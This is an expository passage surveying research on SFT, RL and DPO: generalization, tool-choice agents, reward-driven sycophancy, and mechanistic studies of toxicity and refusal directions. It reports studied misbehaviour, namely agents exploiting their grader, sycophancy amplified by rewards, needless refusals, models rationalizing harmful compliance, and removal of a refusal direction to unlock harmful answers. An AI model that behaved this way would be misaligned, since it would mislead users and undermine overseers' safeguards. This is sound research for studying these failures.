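In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the unchanging prompt, rather than the SFT loss, caused the failure. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the training prompts, the four moves were named up, down, left and right, and in the test prompts they had new names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. After ordinary SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98% of the puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones.

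The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but graded the answers by the old ones, and the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but its answers did not depend on the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

To fix this, they gave the moves four random names in each training example and explained the names in the prompt. Remembering "up" no longer lowered the loss, so the model had to read the explanation. They also tried adding written reasoning to the example answers, with and without the varied names:

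| Training | Original names | Numbers | Letters | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied names | 91% | 89% | 92% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT, fixed names, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 73% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT, varied names, with reasoning | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT with reasoning | 90% | 69% | 76% | 55% | 10% |

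*Sokoban puzzles solved by the Qwen model, from Lin and colleagues.*

The second row shows that SFT can teach a model to follow a changing rule. RL did not contribute to that result, because a search algorithm produced the example answers. Varying the names did not help with harder puzzles, for which the model needed the written reasoning.

The third row is a fairer comparison with RL than the first, because SFT and RL models both reason before answering. SFT with reasoning did better than RL on numbers, slightly worse on letters and much worse on mixed symbols. Much of RL's apparent advantage over ordinary SFT may therefore come from reasoning before answering. In the card game, SFT with reasoning and fixed values beat RL on both simple changes to the card values.

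These results don't show that SFT is better than RL. Lin and colleagues report no separate RL run with varied names, and they used the test scores to pick each method's best checkpoint. The reasoning in the SFT examples also came from another Qwen model trained with RL on the same task, so SFT partly relied on behavior learned through RL.

### Matching the amount of training

Two more challenges to the slogan come from experiments on whether training on math improves reasoning in other subjects. This is a different kind of generalization, because developers want reasoning skills to spread widely but want refusal or tool use to appear only where it belongs. The experiments are still relevant because they show how easily an unequal comparison can make one method look better.

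Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same math problems with reinforcement learning (RL) and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL raised the model's average score on other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well in math but worse on the other tests. Because the RL model had trained on eight answers per problem, the researchers then enlarged the SFT data using the same problems.

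SFT came close to RL on the other tests when it was trained on as many correct answers as RL had sampled, about 39,000. When it was trained on as many answers in total, about 138,000, it did as well as RL, even though about 98,000 of them were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rare methods for solving the problems.

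The best SFT run did better than RL. The RL-trained model wrote 90% of that run's training answers, and a larger Qwen model wrote the other 10%. The result shows that the SFT loss can produce broad transfer, but not that developers could have skipped RL, since RL helped produce the data.

One result from the smaller SFT datasets looks like spillover. The model trained on the larger Qwen model's answers scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, which is much lower than guessing would score. The model had probably learned a way of answering from the math data that the test's scoring software could not parse, so the low score may be a poor measure of what it knew.

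Whether SFT appears to generalize can also depend on how long training lasts. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 math solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at math, little better in some other areas, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science test, from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following.

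More training did not make up for bad data or a weak model. The coding score fell to 20.4% after training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse even with the good data.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same starting model, problems, batch size, maximum answer length and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. However, they did not match the total computation, and SFT on their standard data imitated solutions from a larger model, which GRPO did not have.

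Ren and colleagues' most important finding about when to act is that training on math with long reasoning made the models comply with many more harmful requests. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning had a much smaller effect. After training with long reasoning, 67.3% of responses rationalized helping, for example by calling the request educational, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% in the original model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models learned to keep looking for a way around any obstacle, which is useful in math, and did the same with requests they should have refused.

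### Choosing the right tool

Tool use tests judgment more directly, because an agent has to decide at each step which tool to use, if any. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools, such as one that finds a place's coordinates. One copy learned by SFT on worked examples, and another by GRPO with a reward for correct answers in the right format. With comparable training budgets, accuracy under normal conditions was about 82% after SFT and 91% after GRPO.

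The researchers then set a trap. They kept a familiar tool's name but changed its description to forbid its old use, and they added a tool with a new name that did the job. In a separate test, the familiar tool returned a message saying that it was obsolete and naming a replacement. They repeated both tests with three different tools:

| | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
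| **Calls to the forbidden tool** | | | |
| Distance | 7.9% | 22.0% | 6.4% |
| Coordinates | 1.7% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Adult ticket price | 1.6% | 23.4% | 4.8% |
| **Score for switching to the replacement** | | | |
| Distance | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Coordinates | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Adult ticket price | 0.72 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

*Results from Lv and colleagues. A switching score of 1 means that the agent always switched immediately.*

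SFT taught the agent to choose tools by name, even when the description contradicted the name. The agent was much more responsive to descriptions and messages after RL than after SFT, but the first column shows that it mostly responded to them before training. As in the navigation task, RL's main advantage was that it damaged an existing ability less than SFT did.

The trap still lowered the RL agent's accuracy from 91% to between 64% and 74%, depending on the tool. When the researchers reversed the order in which some tools depended on one another, the RL agent's accuracy fell to 43.6% and the SFT agent's to 39.7%. Both agents often kept using the order they had learned in training, even though the tool descriptions gave the new one.

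Neither method taught the agent when to give up. When a necessary tool failed and no other could replace it, the SFT agent refused to answer only 0.2% of the time, and the RL agent also seldom refused. The SFT agent tended to ignore the error message, while the RL agent acknowledged it and then invented an answer. Every training task had a solution, so the reward never favored stopping.

Lv and colleagues fixed this by altering 30% of the SFT data. They added tool errors followed by recoveries, added unrecoverable failures followed by refusals, and reworded tool names and descriptions. Refusals after an unrecoverable failure rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Nearly all of that increase came from the added unrecoverable failures, since neither of the other two changes raised the rate above about 2%. The agent also did better on altered tasks that it could still solve, so it had not just learned to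 refuse whenever something looked unfamiliar.

The altered data also helped with the trap. For the ticket-price tool, accuracy was 50% below the normal level after ordinary SFT and 30% below it after RL, but only 4% below it after SFT on the altered data. The researchers used the altered data only with SFT, so the comparison doesn't show whether SFT or RL would benefit more from it. It does show that improving the data can help more than switching from SFT to RL.

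### Learning when to take notes

An agent may also need to use a tool more or less often than it did in its training examples. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about whole books while holding at most 20,000 tokens at a time. The agent searches the book and can write notes on what it finds. When its memory fills up, or when it asks to start afresh, *compaction* makes room for more reading by clearing everything except the question, the instructions and the notes.

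The researchers first used SFT on about 6,000 runs by GLM-5.3, a much larger model, which they had also asked to insert notes afterward. The trained model compacted more than four times as often as the original. GRPO then cut the rate to about 0.15 compactions per attempt within about 20 steps, after which it rose slightly over the rest of the run. Without the SFT stage, GRPO drove the rate almost to zero within 20 steps, and it stayed there.

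In a version of the system that also keeps recent work after each compaction, accuracy was 42.4% after SFT alone, 57.5% after RL alone and 66.3% after both. Adding RL to SFT reduced the average length of an attempt from 31,000 tokens to 14,000.

Zhang and colleagues explain that SFT showed the agent how to take notes, but not how well note-taking would work in its own attempts, where it often compacted too much and accumulated errors. RL reinforced the attempts in which the notes helped. RL could not teach note-taking from scratch, because only about 6% of the original model's attempts contained valid notes. Compaction without good notes loses information, so RL without SFT taught the agent to avoid compaction.

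The SFT data probably contributed to the excess compaction. The researchers favored successful runs that included at least one compaction, so compaction was more common in the examples than in a typical run. SFT on a more representative sample might have left less for RL to remove.

The reward also depended on when the agent wrote its notes. The agent got credit for them only if it had written at least one before each compaction and fewer than five in total, with no near-duplicates. The correctness of the final answers was therefore not the only training signal for good note-taking.

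A lower rate doesn't prove better judgment either, because an agent could compact less on every question. The researchers didn't measure how often the agent compacted when it needed to and how often it did so when it didn't need to. The best evidence that it used compaction well is indirect. A version trained with both stages answered 66.9% of questions when it could continue past its first memory limit, compared with 58.6% when it could not.

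### Why an agent's own answers might help

These results suggest two ways on-policy training could make a behavior depend more on context. First, RL can penalize the model's own misplaced uses of the behavior, such as needless refusals or compactions.

The second is that RL may change the model less. Lin and colleagues report that in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), SFT made a model forget more of its earlier abilities than RL did and shifted its output probabilities further. RL trains on answers that the model already gives, so the model tends to stay closer to where it started.

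A simple case shows why the source of the answers matters. Suppose a model gives a right answer to some prompt with probability p, and we want it to be right every time. The smallest change that achieves this removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. Its KL from the original model is

smallest KL = log(1 / p)

If a model is right 25% of the time, the smallest change that makes it always right has a KL of log(4), or 1.39, from the original model. If SFT instead trains the model to always give one particular right answer, which it originally gave once in a thousand attempts, the KL is log(1000), or 6.9. Both trained models are always right, but the second model's KL is about five times as large. RL does not usually find the smallest change exactly, but it can only reinforce answers that the model samples.

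A smaller shift on the training prompts leaves more of the original model intact, including its responses to features that training didn't vary. This could explain why the RL agents kept reading tool descriptions and rules that had changed. But a small KL divergence on the training prompts doesn't limit the shift on other prompts, such as near misses.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea by adding a penalty to SFT for changing the original model's weights or, in another version, its output probabilities. The penalties made SFT better at handling new instructions, but varying the cue (the names in the training prompts) helped more. The penalties could also slightly reduce performance on the original task and on harder puzzles.

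SFT can also use answers close to those the model would give itself. Hou and colleagues found that, with one answer per problem in each dataset, training on answers from the RL-trained copy of the same model led to better transfer than training on answers from a larger model. A 70–30 mixture of the two transferred even better, so the closest answers are not always the best. These results suggest that some of the benefit credited to RL comes from the source of the answers, which developers can change without changing the loss.

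### When the reward favors agreement

RL can teach good judgment only if the reward reflects it. In early runs, Zhang and colleagues found that the note-taking agent often learned to exploit the model that graded its answers. They added a check for vague, hedged and overlong answers, and gave no reward to any attempt that failed it.

A reward model can have a subtler fault, such as a slight preference for answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RL turns such a preference into more agreement. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is RL with a reward learned from people's preferences.) Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 if an answer endorses it and 0 if not. For the model that maximizes the RL objective with a KL penalty, their central theorem gives

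change in agreement rate = Cov( A, exp( r / β ) ) / Z

Here r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, as before. The covariance is over the starting model's answers, and Z is the average of exp( r / β ) over those answers. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp( r / β ). If the penalty is strong, this means agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, but if it is weak, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to raise agreement.

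For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 1 point more than every correcting one, and β is 0.5. RL then multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and the rate rises to 65%. If the correcting answers earn the extra point instead, the same algorithm with the same penalty lowers the rate to 3%. The theorem describes the best model under the objective, regardless of the method used to find it, so it also applies to an ideally trained DPO model with the same implied reward.

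The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model never endorses the false belief, the covariance is zero and there is nothing to amplify. Other things being equal, the change is largest when the model sometimes agrees with the belief and sometimes corrects it.

The researchers tested how often rewards favor agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The models were instructed to agree or to correct, so the exact share might differ for answers given without such instructions.

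They then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, which mimics how RL favors high-reward answers. With more samples, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favored it and fell on the others. Whether the model yielded more or less to a user therefore depended on the reward rather than on any evidence the user had offered.

Shapira and colleagues trace the fault to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If raters prefer the agreeing answer strongly enough on average, a reward model that fits their choices will score it higher too. Raters may prefer it because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake.

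In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Such feedback measures whether an answer pleased the user at the time, not whether it was right.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop RL from increasing agreement, and prove that this penalty otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. It applies only when the user is wrong, so in principle it would not discourage a model from accepting a correct suggestion. But the grader would have to detect false beliefs and subtle forms of agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty.

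Wrong cues can also affect how a model uses text in its prompt. Across four models, SFT increased the use of text that was long, fluent and similar to the question, although none of these features shows that a text is accurate. Later training with DPO and RL strengthened or weakened these preferences, depending on the training data.

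## What does preference training change inside the model?

Preference training could stop a model from writing insults either by erasing what it learned about insults in pretraining or by leaving that knowledge in place and making the model use it less. The outputs look the same either way, so researchers have compared models' weights and internal activity before and after training.

### The parts of a transformer involved

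A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the tokens whose vectors match best get the highest probabilities.

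Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain thousands of neurons per layer. Each neuron has a *key vector* k, which determines when it is active, and a *value vector* v, which is what it adds. If x is the residual stream, an MLP layer adds

g(k₁ · x) v₁ + g(k₂ · x) v₂ + …

The product k · x is large when x points in the same direction as k. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values near zero. When a neuron is active, its value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely.

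A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect some property, such as whether a text is toxic. The probe is a single direction, and its score is how far the activity points in that direction. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### How DPO steered GPT-2 around toxic text

The idea that preference training bypasses an ability instead of removing it comes largely from a study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity probe on about 560,000 labeled online comments. They searched the MLP layers for the value vectors most similar to the probe's direction and found that many of these promote curses and insults. Subtracting one such vector from the residual stream lowered the model's average toxicity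 score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

Next they trained the model with DPO, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. In each pair, the preferred answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected answer was a continuation that they had pushed toward toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.208.

But the weights had hardly changed. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons. Those neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate them. To check that the model could still produce toxic text, the researchers made a small edit to the trained model, and its toxicity returned to 0.458.

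Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's changes to the model are small and spread out because DPO penalizes departures from the reference model. They contrast this with earlier work in which fine-tuning without such a penalty produced localized "wrappers" in late layers. But that work used artificial tasks, so the data differed as well as the loss.

### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

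In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much the toxic neurons contribute to DPO's reduction in toxicity. Lee, who led the GPT-2 study, is a co-author. They used *activation patching*, running the original model with chosen neurons set to their average activity after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explain the reduction, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of it.

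| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Share of DPO's effect reproduced | 24% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 3.1% |
| Original with four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |

*Toxicity scores from Yang and colleagues, who used a different toxicity classifier from Lee and colleagues.*

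The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of DPO's reduction in toxicity, and for very little of it in Gemma and Llama. The rest comes from slight shifts across the whole network. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons into four groups by whether their value vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or slightly negative before training. DPO slightly lowered the activity of neurons that point toward toxicity and slightly raised the activity of those that point away. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's result in two models and exceeded it in the other two.

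The four groups cover every combination of the two properties, but they include only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is about half of all MLP neurons. The contribution of the other half rose, offsetting part of the reduction. Patching sometimes beat DPO, probably because it left these neurons out. The result is good evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't identify four separate mechanisms.

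This corrects the explanation of how DPO works but doesn't overturn the claim that the ability remains, since the value vectors in all four models again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals. The way the neurons are grouped also depends on treating toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced one kind of toxicity while increasing another.

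### Does the shift depend on the prompt?

If DPO shifts the residual stream by the same amount on every prompt, the new behavior is likely to be blanket. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives a reason to expect something close to this. Let h(x) be the model's final internal state on prompt x, and let e⁺ and e⁻ be the stored vectors for a better and a worse next token. The gap between their log probabilities is

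log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = h(x) · (e⁺ − e⁻)

Moving the internal state along e⁺ − e⁻ widens this gap fastest, whatever the prompt. Using a further approximation from earlier work, *MetaSteer* describes DPO as adding one fixed direction to the internal state. In the three-weight refusal example, this would be like raising only the bias b.

A fixed shift is enough to fit the preference data when the same kind of answer is preferred in every pair. In both toxicity studies, the preferred continuation was always the nontoxic one, so nothing in the data rewarded keeping the ability to quote an insult for a content moderator, for example. Neither study tested such requests.

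But a fixed shift can't fit refusal data that include near misses, which are similar prompts where the opposite answer is preferred. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it doesn't rule out a shift that depends on the prompt.

Something like a fixed shift also appears after SFT. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues, who compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. The difference was enough to identify the topic even on the first few tokens of random text, where the topic was irrelevant. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, without changing the loss, largely removed this difference.

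### An error signal that survives anti-sycophancy training

Sycophancy raises a similar question, which is whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake failed to detect it or detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied this in 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In some prompts, a user gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. In others, the model had to judge a standalone statement.

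Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers. The two tasks shared a median of 67% of their top heads. In Gemma 2 2B, silencing the 13 shared heads raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on standalone statements went from 69% to 70%.

That supports the view that these heads help the model resist a mistaken user, but it also means the model can judge statements without them. The effect isn't consistent across models. In Qwen3 8B, which initially agreed with every wrong user, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points.

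Pandey then trained two models with DPO on 1,000 response pairs. The better answer disagreed and corrected the mistake when the user was wrong, and agreed when the user was right. The questions therefore formed prompt pairs, and a model couldn't do well by always disagreeing. A control run used the same prompts with the better and worse labels randomly shuffled, which kept the amount of training the same but removed any consistent preference.

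Pandey tested whether the error signal survived by training a probe to detect when a user is wrong, then applying it to standalone statements. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random false statement above a random true one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with wrong users** | | |
| Before training | 28% | 52% |
| After anti-sycophancy DPO | 2% | 28% |
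| **Probe score** | | |
| Before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| After anti-sycophancy DPO | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| After DPO with shuffled labels | 0.843 | 0.676 |

*Results from Pandey. The 28% given earlier for Gemma comes from a separate test.*

Sycophancy fell sharply in both models, but the probe scores barely moved, staying within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The Mistral result is more convincing because Gemma's probe was weak from the start. As with toxicity, DPO changed the behavior but left the underlying information in place.

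### A surviving signal may not control the behavior

A model can keep an ability or signal through training without using it at the right times. As an invented example, suppose a model disagrees with a user with probability σ(b + w × error), where σ is the logistic function and the error signal is 1 if the user is wrong and 0 if not. At the start, b = −2 and w = 1. One training run raises b by 3, and another raises w by 3.

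| | Disagrees with wrong users | Disagrees with right users | Disagrees with wrong users after removal of the error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| b raised | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| w raised | 88% | 12% | 12% |

Both runs reduce sycophancy by the same amount, and a probe would find the same error signal in all three models. But raising b produces a model that contradicts nearly everyone, while raising w produces one that contradicts mainly people who are wrong. One way to tell these two models apart is to test them on users who are right, whom the sycophancy rates in Pandey's table leave out. Another is to remove the error signal. This lowers disagreement with wrong users by 15 points both before training and after raising b, but by 76 points after raising w.

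Pandey ran a version of the removal test on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and on Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same pretrained weights but newer post-training. The older model agreed with wrong users 39% of the time, and the newer one 3.5%. Removing the direction that marks a wrong user raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. This suggests that the newer model's disagreement depends more on detecting the error, as happens in the simple example when w rises. The evidence from the two small DPO-trained models is harder to interpret. Removing the direction for false statements from Mistral lowered its sycophancy by 14% before DPO and by 22% after, the opposite of what we would expect from the simple example.

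A model can also become more sycophantic while its error-detecting heads change little. Pandey found that Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO on other data, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. The correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks was 0.85 in both models.

### The refusal direction

A model can refuse or comply because of an internal signal that doesn't match whether the request is harmful. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average internal activity on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from the model's activity made it comply with many harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

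Later work has found more than one such direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can produce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and unclear requests, and finds that their directions differ. However, strengthening any of them leads to much the same trade-off between correct and needless refusals. This seems to change how readily the model refuses, much as the system prompts tested by Gupta and Tanwisuth did, without making it better at telling which requests to refuse.

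### What turns refusal on

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the refusal direction is distinct from the model's judgment that a request is harmful. They examined models' activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a little later because the chat template adds markers after the request.

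At the end of the request, the model's activity grouped requests by harmfulness, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, the activity grouped them by what the model was about to do, so wrongly refused requests resembled correctly refused ones. The model had apparently classed the wrongly refused requests as harmless and refused them anyway. Refusal was therefore badly conditioned, since the right cue was available inside the model but something else, perhaps a refusal trigger, determined the response.

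To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless instructions, each with an added question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Steering the model along a harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

A reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that answering "No" to this question is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, just making refusal words more likely. If so, it could favor the word "No" regardless of the model's judgment, so this half of the test is weaker than it looks. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem.

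It is also less clear where the model represents wrongly refused requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds them mixed in with requests that the model answers, at the layer where the refusal direction best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Studies may disagree because they examine different layers or tokens, but the disagreement leaves open whether the usual refusal direction causes needless refusals.

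*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined which information affects refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgments, copied internal activity from one request into the model's run on the other, and measured how far its moral judgment and tendency to refuse moved. Copying only the activity along 16 directions that carry moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment, but 24% of the effect on refusal. Doing the same with a single direction for harm reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal.

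Refusal in Olmo 3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal, but not on much of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. With so few pairs, though, the gap between refusal and judgment was not statistically clear, and this model rarely refuses. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while the single harm direction reproduced only 59% of the effect on refusal. The two models differ in their pretraining, their post-training data and much else, so this comparison can't show whether a training objective caused the difference.

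Developers could also directly train the link between a model's harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) does this with fine-tuning to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. In principle, the same link could reduce over-refusal if the model's harmfulness signal is accurate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

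### Comparing SFT, DPO and RL from the inside

Like DPO, SFT leaves a model's existing abilities in place. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that SFT mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, and that much of the change is in the model's style. Methods may differ in how much they change the model.

Olmo 3's developers released the intermediate models, so researchers can compare successive training stages. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the directions that carry moral content and found that SFT rotated them by about 40 degrees, while DPO and RL barely moved them afterward. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, about twice what a matched random comparison gave. However, SFT came first, which could explain why it changed the most.

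Studies that start SFT and RL from the same model avoid this problem. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) cites earlier work in which SFT shifted models' overall activity or output probabilities more than RL did. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* describes a comparison of individual features that found a similar result. These findings fit the earlier evidence that RL preserves more of what a model could already do.

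How large a change appears depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of a small Gemma model on four tasks. After SFT on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's activity in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original model's. When a sparse autoencoder split that activity into separate features, the similarity was only 0.56.

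Even with a cosine of 0.96, the difference can be more than a quarter as large as the activity itself. Similarity scores near 1 in other studies, including those of DPO, are therefore weak evidence that little of importance has changed. Part of the drop to 0.56 may be an artifact, because the autoencoder was built for the original model and may describe the trained one less well.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of preference methods. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods, using versions of one preference dataset, and then used probes to tell better answers from worse ones. The probes did better after GRPO and KTO than on the original models, and about the same after PPO (an older RL method) and SimPO. In the Llama and Qwen models, they did worse after DPO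 and ORPO.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that directly comparing the probabilities of two answers disrupts the model's existing representation of quality. But SimPO, a close relative of DPO that also compares fixed response pairs, did not cause this damage. Weaker probes did not mean worse behavior either. On a general test of answer quality, Llama's score rose from 6.33 to 6.45 after DPO but fell to 2.12 after ORPO. The methods also needed the data in different forms, so the loss was not the only difference between them.

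They also found that after KTO, the activity of a chosen internal feature varied more from prompt to prompt, which they take as a sign of greater dependence on context. This variation could equally reflect dependence on the wrong parts of the context. Researchers would need to measure the feature on prompt pairs to check whether it changes with the cue, and they would need several training runs per method. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* points out that studies of fine-tuning usually compare one original model with one trained model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a method from chance differences between runs.

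## Can the training prompt be used to confine a behavior?

Wrong cues, such as alarming words and chat templates, usually get into training data by accident, but a developer can also add one on purpose. If an unwanted behavior comes to depend on a particular instruction in the prompt, leaving that instruction out should make the behavior disappear.

*Inoculation prompting* tries to use the training prompt to confine an unwanted behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed it independently, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*. It is meant for data that teach something useful and something harmful at once, such as coding solutions that help a model learn Python but cheat on the tests. Each training prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted behavior, and the instruction is removed when people use the model.

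The developer adds a sentence describing the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, where it serves as the cue, and still trains with plain SFT on the same answers. To write that sentence, the developer must know about the behavior before training.

### Spanish in capital letters

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered ordinary chat prompts in capitalized Spanish. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish," the trained model answered chat prompts in English but still often used capitals. When the system prompt during training was instead "You always capitalize your responses," the model still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals. The Spanish instruction also reduced capitalization in GPT-4.1, though not in a smaller Qwen model.

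In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The trained model normally used Spanish about 60% of the time, but it never used Spanish when only the Spanish half of the training answers had the instruction.

The researchers also used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on data that cause emergent misalignment, such as insecure code. The prompt greatly reduced the models' general misalignment, but they still wrote insecure code.

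Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four other problems, including reliance on a wrong cue. They trained a Llama model to rate restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. The inoculation prompt stated this pattern. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best version of the prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data.

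The training prompt's wording can matter a great deal. On the greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user is always right, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less sycophantic, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

### Why the instruction helps

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. This fits the SFT gradient, which shrinks as an example answer becomes more likely. For example, if the model already speaks Spanish when told to, the Spanish in the answers adds almost nothing to the gradient.

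An invented example shows this effect and a less welcome one. Suppose a model's logit for using Spanish is the sum of a bias and a weight on the training prompt, and its logit for using capitals has the same form. Both biases start at −4, so without any special prompt the model shows each trait 1.8% of the time. We train the model until it shows both traits 95% of the time, then test it without the training prompt.

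| System prompt during training | Spanish at test | Capitals at test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 37% | 37% |
| An instruction to speak Spanish | 1.8% | 37% |

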